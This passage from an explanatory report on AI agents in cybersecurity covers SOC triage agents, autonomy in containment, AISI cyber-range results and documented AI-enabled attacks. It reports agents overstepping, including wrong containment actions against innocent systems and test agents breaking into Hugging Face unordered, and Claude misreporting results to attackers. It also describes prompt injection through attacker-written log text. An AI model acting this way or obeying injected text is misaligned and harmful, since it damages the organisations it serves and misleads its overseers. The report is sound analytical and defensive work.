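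The figure of 6.5 also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. Microsoft's agent made none on the 93 emails in the sample, but only 11 of those were malicious. Bono therefore altered some of its verdicts to see how people would react. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono concludes that there is little point in asking people to recheck emails the agent has cleared. But the result also means people are a weak safeguard against the agent's most dangerous errors. If the agent wrongly cleared one malicious email in five, it and the analysts would together catch about 70% of malicious emails, while unaided analysts caught 79%. The difference was not statistically significant, though a trial of this size can't rule out a real loss.

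The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested an agent from the vendor Dropzone AI and found that analysts who used it finished investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy. Dropzone AI's *AI in the SOC* calls the study independent and says it involved 148 analysts but only two scenarios. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the study covered only escalated alerts that needed a person to validate a malicious finding. It therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm or dismiss a real attack in an ordinary alert queue.

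Academic results are more mixed. In a controlled study from *ContextBuddy* (2025), people classified 65.4% of alerts correctly on their own and 86.5% with one form of AI help. A second, more interactive form brought no improvement, perhaps partly because participants always used it last.

Banstola and colleagues provide the best evidence from daily work. They built an agent that gathers evidence and drafts a report, and six experienced analysts used it on 108 real alerts over the last four months of the study. The researchers estimate that it saved the heaviest users 30–50% of their time, though they compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. The analysts also chose which alerts to give it.

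Those analysts trusted the agent's evidence more than its judgement. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of their final reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those involved a kind of network tunnel that students at the university often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew this from experience, but the agent had no tool that could provide this information.

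Analysts also wanted evidence they could check quickly. They used the agent on only three alerts in its first four weeks. Use rose sharply after the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, although its analysis was the same. The screenshots came straight from the source, so analysts didn't have to check them the way they would check a sentence written by the model.

### How well do agents investigate alone?

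Benchmarks can measure accuracy better than field studies because the researchers know which alerts are real. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that fewer benchmarks cover defence than attack, but several have appeared since 2025.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario, 225 of which came from the attack. The agents had to decide which logs to search before closing an alert or passing it on. Five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1 (April 2025), missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

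Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One design, which chose each search after seeing the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty and 30.3% when at least one found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Telling an agent to review its own verdict didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong.

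Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. With the same model, it missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and passed on 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18% that were real. The large improvement suggests that an agent's design matters as much as its model. However, they designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so AIDA may do worse on other attacks.

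Agents have more trouble after a break-in. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten compromised computers and the alerts from a security product. The models had to work out what had happened and plan the clean-up. AI judges scored their reports against checklists written by security experts. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and planned a fix for everything on even one computer.

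The models usually found problems that an alert had pointed to. They were worse at searching the disk for traces that hadn't triggered an alert, including the hidden programs and settings that let an intruder return. They also tended to propose the first obvious fix and leave out the rest. A company that followed their advice might delete the malicious program and declare the incident over while the intruder's spare login still worked.

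Amazon Web Services reports better results for its own agent. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) found in *SIR-Bench* that the agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of harmless alerts. They estimate that experienced analysts working under time pressure recognise 85–90% and dismiss 70–80%. By these vendor figures, the agent does about as well as analysts on harmless alerts and better on real attacks. But about 60% of the test cases were real attacks, while in most security operations centres nearly all alerts are harmless.

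### Ten real alerts among 10,000

Suppose a large company gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. Its agent flags 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it flags

0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 199.8 ≈ 209 alerts

Fewer than 10 of the 209 alerts are real, or about one in 22. Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure of a triage agent, because this agent judges 98% of all alerts correctly, while a program that closed every alert without examining it would be right 99.9% of the time.

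The table applies the same mix of alerts to the results above. AIDA's false alarm rate is calculated from its published results. Either system might perform differently on another company's alerts.

| Agent | Real alerts flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | Flags per day | Share of flags that are real | Real alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 95% | 2% | 209 | 4.5% | One every two days |
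| AIDA | 96.9% | About 1% | About 120 | About 8% | One every three days |
| Amazon's agent | 97.1% | 26.6% | About 2,670 | 0.4% | One every three days |

Small tests can't show whether an agent's false alarm rate is low enough. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms, but its two test sets together contained only 80 harmless alerts. Even a perfect score on 80 alerts is consistent with a false alarm rate of almost 4%, or nearly 400 false alarms a day in this example.

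The example agent would still save a lot of work. If an analyst needs 10 minutes per alert, reading all 10,000 would take about 200 people, while five could handle 209. No company employs 200 people to read alerts, so the agent should be compared with what companies do now, which is probably to ignore many of them.

If the agent closes the other 9,791 alerts without anyone seeing them, it closes a real attack about every two days. Spot checks would rarely catch these mistakes. If analysts reread a random 1% of the closed alerts, they would read 98 a day and find a missed attack about once every 200 days. Planting harmless imitations of attacks in the queue and counting how many the agent closes would be more informative.

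The example treats each real alert as a separate attack, which may be too pessimistic. If an attack sets off three alerts and the agent has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it misses all three only once in 8,000 attacks. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misunderstands one alert may well misunderstand the next for the same reason. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, all five designs missed the same 26 attack alerts.

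### Should an agent act without asking?

The main argument for letting agents act automatically is speed. If an intruder steals a password at two in the morning and copies a customer database by half past, an agent that waits for approval until the office opens can only record the theft. Attackers who use agents can work at any hour and pursue many victims at once. According to SecurityWeek, the NCSC said in July 2026 that it had "not yet seen fully autonomous attacks operating across the complete intrusion lifecycle". That month, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face over a period that ran from a Saturday to a Monday.

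An agent that acts on a false alarm can cause the same kind of harm as an attack. Disconnecting the wrong server may stop a shop from taking orders or a hospital from reading test results. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this in a simulation where an attack continued while the agent investigated. The agent could isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. Four models each handled 40 incidents and took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of them, depending on the model.

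The models correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets. GPT-5.2 intervened in every incident, on average at the fourth of 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually waited until the tenth or eleventh step and made the fewest mistakes, but it took no containment action in more than a third of the incidents. Newer models may show more restraint. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which could have encouraged the models to use them. Still, a company would need much better results before letting an agent disconnect its servers.

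Because real attacks are rare, an agent should respond automatically only if a wrong action does little harm. In the example, the agent raises about 21 false alarms for every real alert it flags. If it acted on every flag, stopping one attack early would have to prevent more harm than 21 wrong actions cause. Making 21 employees log in again would almost certainly be worth it, but shutting down 21 working services probably wouldn't be.

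### Between approval and autonomy

A company can give an agent more freedom for some actions than for others. It could let the agent end a suspicious login session or block an outside address for an hour, but require approval before the agent shuts down a database or deletes an account. The block would expire unless an analyst confirmed it, so a mistaken block made at night would last only an hour.

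Whether an action can be undone is a useful test, but it isn't enough. An administrator can reconnect a hospital server in seconds, but doctors may already have spent an hour without it. Scale also matters, because isolating 500 laptops closes the office, while isolating one is only a nuisance. The harness could therefore limit how many actions the agent takes in an hour and keep a list of systems it may never touch.

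Software outside the model could also refuse to isolate a computer until the agent has fetched trustworthy evidence about it. In Barnes's simulation, no model fetched such evidence about the target before more than 54.2% of its containment actions. This check wouldn't guarantee that the agent had understood the evidence, but it would stop the agent from acting without fetching any.

Lazer and colleagues describe a proposal to divide the work by giving each defensive agent one stage or a narrow part of it, which also makes the agents easier to train. The agent that reads logs would then be unable to disconnect anything. Banstola and colleagues went further and gave their agent only a fixed set of tools that could read but not change the centre's systems, so the worst a failed run could do was waste an investigation. Read-only access is a sensible starting point, but it can't stop an attack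 that succeeds before an analyst reads the report.

### Why attackers would target a defensive agent

An agent that investigates attacks has to read text that attackers wrote. For example, when somebody tries to log in to a website, the log may record whatever they typed as a username. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a log that records input exactly passes this text to every program that reads it, and if one of those programs is a language model, the attacker can attempt prompt injection. The attacker can reach the agent this way without knowing its email address or luring it to a web page.

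The usual advice to keep untrusted text away from an agent is hard to follow when the agent monitors for attacks, because that text may be evidence of one. A prompt injection in the text could get the agent to dismiss a real intrusion or to use the company's own defences against a healthy system.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested such attacks on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Crude commands to ignore its instructions failed, but other kinds of planted text worked. The model was much easier to mislead when it summarised logs than when it classified them or recommended a response. A misleading summary could do a lot of damage, since a busy analyst may read nothing else. Barnes found that obvious injections were also less effective on newer models, influencing their actions in at most 7% of cases, compared with 15–25% for text that fitted the situation.

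Defensive agents are also attractive targets because of their access. Even an agent with read-only access could reveal which computers are unpatched, who is on duty and what the team knows about the intruder. Banstola and colleagues ran their models on the university's own hardware so that internal names and addresses would stay on its network. A hijacked read-only agent could also mislead the analyst, and Microsoft's trial suggests that people often accept an agent's judgment when it wrongly calls something harmless.

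### The UK's "red" and "blue" agents

In July 2026 the NCSC set out a plan called Cyber Shield to protect government networks and essential services such as energy and water. "Red" agents would search systems for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend them in real time, detecting and containing intrusions and fixing problems automatically. The Record reports that the organisations that own the systems would control the agents.

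Futurescot lists six capabilities the plan requires: AI reliable enough for owners to trust it with live changes, agents that cooperate across organisations, automated discovery and repair of flaws, shared detection and response, scanning of the country's networks, and nationwide blocking of known threats. Some of these still need research. Reliability is probably the hardest to achieve, given how often the models in Barnes's simulation acted against the wrong target.

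Most of Cyber Shield doesn't exist yet. The director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, said in May that the capability should be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In July the NCSC was still inviting partners to help develop it, and CPO Magazine called the design vague. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* explains that the agents would first identify weaknesses and threats, and later make automated repairs.

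The government has tried using AI for part of the red side's work. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly events at which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search their public code for flaws. In a month they found 407 possible weaknesses, some already known, and fixed all the critical ones. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, excluding the time staff spent checking the results. A second phase will include private code.

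Defenders need agreement on what their agents may do, and better models won't remove that obstacle. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, and quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker's agent can disable a server without anyone's consent, but before a defender's agent could do so at a hospital, the hospital would have to agree which servers it may act on, who can overrule it, and who is responsible for the harm if it is wrong.

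## How far can agents carry out cyberattacks, in tests and in practice?

In tests, the best AI agents can take over a well-protected simulated company network without human help. Spies and criminals also use agents in real attacks, sometimes to do most of the work. But in the best-documented case people still chose the victims, and most known misuse of AI is in preparing attacks rather than carrying them out.

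### Assisted and autonomous attacks

In a typical intrusion, the attacker looks for a weak point, gets into one computer, obtains passwords or wider permissions, moves on to other computers (lateral movement), and then steals data or does damage. An attack is AI-assisted if a person carries out these stages with a model's help, for example by having it write a malicious program. It is autonomous if an agent chooses and carries out the steps itself, without a person approving them.

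Many attacks are partly autonomous. A person might pick a target, leave an agent to search the network overnight, and then decide in the morning what to steal. One way to judge how autonomous such an attack was is to ask how far it would have got if the person had walked away after starting it.

An agent can also be autonomous without doing anything new. One that tries to exploit the same ten well-known weaknesses on every website it can find may need no supervision, but a person with little skill could do the same thing more slowly.

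### The first simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model must find a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks in April 2026. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

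A real intrusion needs many such successes in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to work through from beginning to end. In one called The Last Ones, the agent must steal data from a protected database on a network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the skills required, including exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how an unfamiliar program operates. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

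Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

A small gain in reliability can make a large difference over so many steps. If an agent has the same independent chance p of completing each step, its chance of completing all 32 is

p^32

An agent would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six times in ten. With a 90% chance at each step, it would finish only about 3% of the time. These are not measured rates, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry many of them, but they show why a model can seem to go suddenly from failing to succeeding.

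By May, Mythos Preview's success rate on one cyber range had risen to six in ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the systems that run industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The model had failed Cooling Tower in April, but that was weak evidence of how it would handle industrial systems, because it had got stuck among the ordinary office computers.

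AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for a wider range of work. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend.

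These early ranges were easy in some ways, because AISI had planted weaknesses for the agents to find, nobody was defending the network, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, had no planted route. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The agents were told to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They started with no login details for the network and had to find their own route.

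AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on the range, which AISI had expected to remain difficult for some time. The table combines that report with details from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

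| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that headlines comparing those five hours with the five months AISI spent on the range were comparing passing a test with building it. A fair comparison would need human attackers on the same network.

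The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol almost completes The Last Ones, the older range. The model's failure on Zero Energy suggests that the newer range is much harder, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this reliably, although they are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. How much the result says about real companies depends more on the conditions of the test:

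| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Made it easier than for a member of the public, whose model may refuse |
| Automated protection was running, but no security team | Made it easier, because nobody could notice the agent and cut it off |
| A setup error gave the agents extra access to internal systems | Made it easier, by sparing them part of the break-in |
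| One Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the newest updates | Probably made it easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear: there was less to search, but there were also fewer ways in |
| The agents had no internet access and no human adviser | Probably made it harder |

AISI says the setup error in effect let the agents start with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore much better evidence that they can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

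The other large gap is the lack of a security team. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a watchful team time to spot something odd, but a company with nobody on duty at the weekend would benefit much less from that delay. AISI also didn't ask the agents to avoid detection or to keep their access afterwards, so the test doesn't show how they would fare against people trying to remove them.

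AISI also calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or an expert steering the agent might improve on it. That seems right for the models' abilities, but a criminal using the public product could achieve less than this result, because safeguards may stop them long before they reach the limit of what the model can do.

AISI was surprised that the models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where agents could rely on known techniques.

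OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy supports the rating under the second criterion but doesn't test the first, which concerns real critical systems. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and it vets security professionals who want fewer refusals.

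### Tests by other organisations

Irregular, a company that evaluates models, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones, 17% of the hard ones and also none of the elite ones.

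A model that took over Zero Energy in every completed run still failed most of Irregular's harder tasks, probably because a network offers an attacker many possible routes, while a task about one well-made product may offer only one. GPT-6 Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels reflect difficulty for people better than for models.

The harness can matter as much as the model. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and its rivals. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testers should measure the whole system, including its tools and how much it does without human help. Booz Allen sells cyber services and has an interest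 in alarming its customers, but this conclusion agrees with Liu's finding for coding agents. It also means that restricting the few strongest models gives less protection than a ranking of models without harnesses would suggest.

Researchers outside government have begun to build similar tests that anyone can run. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading systems complete "a non-trivial fraction" of its realistic attack tasks, and that some found flaws its designers had not included. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, warns that the simpler flag-finding tests may soon be too easy to show differences between models, and calls for test networks with active defenders. RAND also saw one model save time and money by continuing from where a different model had stopped. An agent could therefore attack a company faster if the company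 had only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion.

Open-weight models matter especially because anyone can download them, and attackers can run them where the supplier can't see. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

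However, a low price per run doesn't necessarily make a model useful to an attacker. DeepSeek V4-Pro completed less of The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was never among the best at hacking. An attacker gains nothing from running a cheap model seventy times if every run fails. Cheap models are more useful against easy targets, where an attacker with a long list of potential victims needs only a few successes.

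### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed account of attackers using an agent for most of an operation, in an espionage campaign it had detected that September. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

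Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few key points, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. A later Anthropic report, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), explains that the group connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools. The group's own harness let the agent run those tools, read the results and choose what to do next.

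Claude also sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80–90% figure describes the agent's share of the work, which is different from its control over the campaign. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person makes six decisions, the agent has done more than 99% of the work by count, but the six decisions may include which company to attack and what to steal. If the people had walked away, the campaign would probably have stalled at the first approval, so by that test it was only partly autonomous.

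Outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that investigators usually share after an attack, such as the addresses the attackers used, so other companies could not check the story or look for the same group in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than honest users did. Others noted that a company selling AI benefits from a story about how capable its AI is.

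The missing traces are the most serious of these problems because they leave Anthropic as the only source for what happened. The point about novelty is true but doesn't contradict Anthropic, whose claim was about who carried out the steps, not how clever they were. In 2025 it was reasonable for Tentler to doubt whether any agent could manage long stretches of an intrusion, but the tests The Last Ones and Zero Energy have since shown that agents can. Those tests used newer models, so they can't confirm what happened in 2025.

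### What 832 banned accounts reveal

One campaign can't show how attackers typically use AI. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

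Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds (560) used it to develop malicious software, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, the stage at which attackers inside a network have to respond to what they find.

Those figures are the best evidence that in most AI-enabled attacks that year, AI assisted people rather than acting autonomously. Counting the users of agents would be a poor way to measure autonomy. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, but most of them seem to have used it to write software that a person then put to use.

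Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Because the points are added rather than multiplied, an account can score fairly high without an identified victim. The score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More accounts asked for help with work inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

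The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100, although it used 30 techniques from the catalogue, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out for the harness that linked those techniques together. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for such a harness, so a defender who only counts techniques would miss the most important feature of the attack.

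### What one company's bans cannot show

Anthropic can study only the attackers it catches. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. That rise means the ratio of riskier to low-risk accounts went from about 0.5 to about 1.3. By a rough calculation, detection could explain the whole rise, even if attackers had not changed, if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones.

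That would be a large improvement in detection, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. But the study can't separate the two causes.

The 6.5% figure could be too low, because someone Anthropic bans for writing a malicious program never gets the chance to use Claude inside a victim's network. Careful attackers may also use Claude for the harmless-looking parts of an attack and another model for the rest. But the figure could also be too high, because the researchers needed detailed records, and busy accounts that were already attacking somebody may have left more of them.

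The study also leaves out everyone who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model privately. Those people may well differ from Claude's users, since an attacker planning a long, noisy operation has good reason to avoid a provider that can read the requests. A provider can also see what its model was asked to do, but often can't tell whether the attack worked.

Finally, the study period ended in March 2026, before AISI had seen any model finish The Last Ones. The study describes well how people misused Claude during that year, but it is weak evidence of how attackers work now.

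### What changed in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, officials warned of attacks that they had not yet seen in large numbers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but cyberattacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that companies were finding, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

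Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These harnesses were designed for authorised security testing, but attackers now run them with cheap open models or with access they buy from illegal resellers.

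The two November statements conflict less than they seem to. The first compared exploitation with the large number of newly discovered flaws, while the second was about attackers using AI, who can do plenty of harm with flaws that were already well known. Victims also take time to notice and report intrusions, so a rise that began in September might not have been clear to officials until well into November.

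The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent framework. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Attackers are increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous frameworks that run several agents, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November under the heading "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

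This is an important change from the banned accounts, where most attackers asked a model for software and then used it themselves. Someone who runs an offensive framework lets it carry out part of the attack, including choosing what to try next.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the frameworks exploit are new and that their tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But an agent works faster and searches more thoroughly than a person, learns immediately from a failed attempt and costs little to run. It can now take only minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years.

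The attacks are also noisy, so a team watching for them can detect them fairly easily, though the NCSC warns that later frameworks may be quieter. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

### Has the era of autonomous attacks arrived?

Booz Allen says that "autonomous offensive cyber has arrived". Its evidence includes its own test, the 2025 espionage campaign, the July breach of Hugging Face, and reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous capabilities against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. By contrast, the NCSC's Horne said the risk was growing because attackers can now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

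Much of this disagreement disappears once autonomy and novelty are separated. Booz Allen's claim is about who carries out the attack, and the NCSC's is about what methods the attacker uses. An agent can run an entire attack with methods from ten years ago. The evidence for autonomy varies a good deal, however:

| Evidence | What people did | What the AI did | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the 832 banned accounts | Carried out the attack | Helped write and disguise software | Assisted attacks |
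| 2025 espionage campaign | Chose targets, approved key steps, checked results | Most of the steps in between | Partly autonomous attacks, on Anthropic's word |
| Offensive frameworks, autumn 2026 | Started the framework, and perhaps more | Searched for and exploited known weaknesses | Growing automation, with an unclear human share |
| Zero Energy | Set the goal and the starting point | Everything else | Autonomous ability, with no defenders |
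| Hugging Face breach | Ran a test | Chose the target and carried out the attack | Autonomous action against a real company, but nobody ordered it |

The Hugging Face breach is the strongest evidence that agents can get into a working company's systems without a person guiding them. It is less clear evidence of what criminals could do, because the hundreds of agents involved had reduced safeguards and ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. A criminal group would have to set up its own agents and computers. But it would also give clearer orders, so the agents would not have to come up with the idea of breaking in themselves.

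There is no well-documented case of an attacker giving an agent a goal and the agent completing the attack without further human involvement. The NCSC had not seen one by July 2026, and its November warning described faster, cheaper and more persistent attackers rather than fully autonomous attacks. Agents seem capable of autonomous attacks, but it seems premature to say that most attackers use them that way.

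The NCSC's point about familiar methods is well supported for now but may not stay true for long. The Astra models did original research in Zero Energy because the easy routes were missing. Real attackers seldom need new methods because so many organisations leave the easy routes open. If those organisations fixed their known weaknesses, attackers would have more reason to use agents that can find unknown ones. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), written in response to Zero Energy, states that these models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

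Agents can also increase the risk of attack using only familiar methods. A small firm that has left an old server unpatched for three years may have been safe mainly because nobody had bothered to look. An agent that can check thousands of such firms cheaply removes that protection.

It may remain hard to tell how autonomous real attacks are. The victim can see what an intruder did, but not whether a person approved each step. Speed is a clue, but ordinary automated software is fast too. The model's supplier can see the instructions and the agent's requests, but may not know what happened on the victim's network. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no supplier has those records, and investigators may have to seize the computer the agent ran on to learn how much it did alone.

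## Do agents help attackers more than defenders?

AI agents help both sides, and who gains more depends largely on how quickly the victim installs patches. The maker of a program that updates itself can find a flaw and fix it for nearly every user within days. Attackers gain more against organisations that take weeks or months to install a patch. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which effect is larger overall.

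### The case for each side

The argument that agents favour attackers usually has three premises. One is that a company has to protect every server, account and program it uses, while an intruder needs only one way in. An agent that can check everything cheaply makes it more likely that somebody finds the one weak spot. This premise holds for getting in, but an intruder who wants to steal a database still has many steps to complete, and setting off a single alarm may end the attack.

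Another premise is that attackers lose little when their agents make mistakes. An offensive agent that crashes a server can move on to the next victim, while a defensive agent's mistakes harm the organisation it works for. Attackers can therefore use unreliable agents sooner than defenders can. The premise fits criminals better than spies, who may lose months of work if an agent's mistake exposes them.

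The third premise is that a patch reveals the flaw it repairs, which endangers anyone who hasn't installed it.

The argument that agents help defenders more depends mostly on the advantages of software developers. Developers own the code, so they have design documents and tests that an outsider may lack. They can also run an agent on a new version before anyone else has a copy, and a single fix protects every user who installs it. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic reports that Mozilla then shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in a single release. An attacker has to use an exploit on one victim after another, and it fails on any machine that has already been patched.

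These advantages are weaker for a company that only uses the software, because it has to wait for the maker to fix flaws. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that agents could eventually let organisations find and patch flaws in other companies' products themselves. That would shorten the wait, but their own patches could break the software or conflict with the maker's next update.

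### How long is a system exposed?

A simple model shows how the two arguments fit together. Count the days from the moment the maker publishes a patch. If an organisation installs the patch after P days and a working exploit exists after E days, the organisation is exposed for

max(0, P − E) days

| Patch installed | Exploit exists | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| After 14 days | After 10 days | 4 |
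| After 14 days | After 1 day | 13 |
| After 2 days | After 1 day | 1 |
| After 14 days | 30 days before the patch | 44 |

If agents cut the time needed to write an exploit from ten days to one, an organisation that patches after two weeks is exposed for 13 days instead of four. If the organisation then cuts its patching time to two days, its exposure falls to one day, which is less than before attackers had agents.

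If exploits appear after one hour instead of one day, exposure grows by less than a day, so once they appear almost immediately, the total depends almost entirely on how fast people patch. The exception is the last row, where an attacker found the flaw before the maker did. Only finding the flaw earlier can remove those first 30 days of exposure, which is the main argument for using agents to search for flaws.

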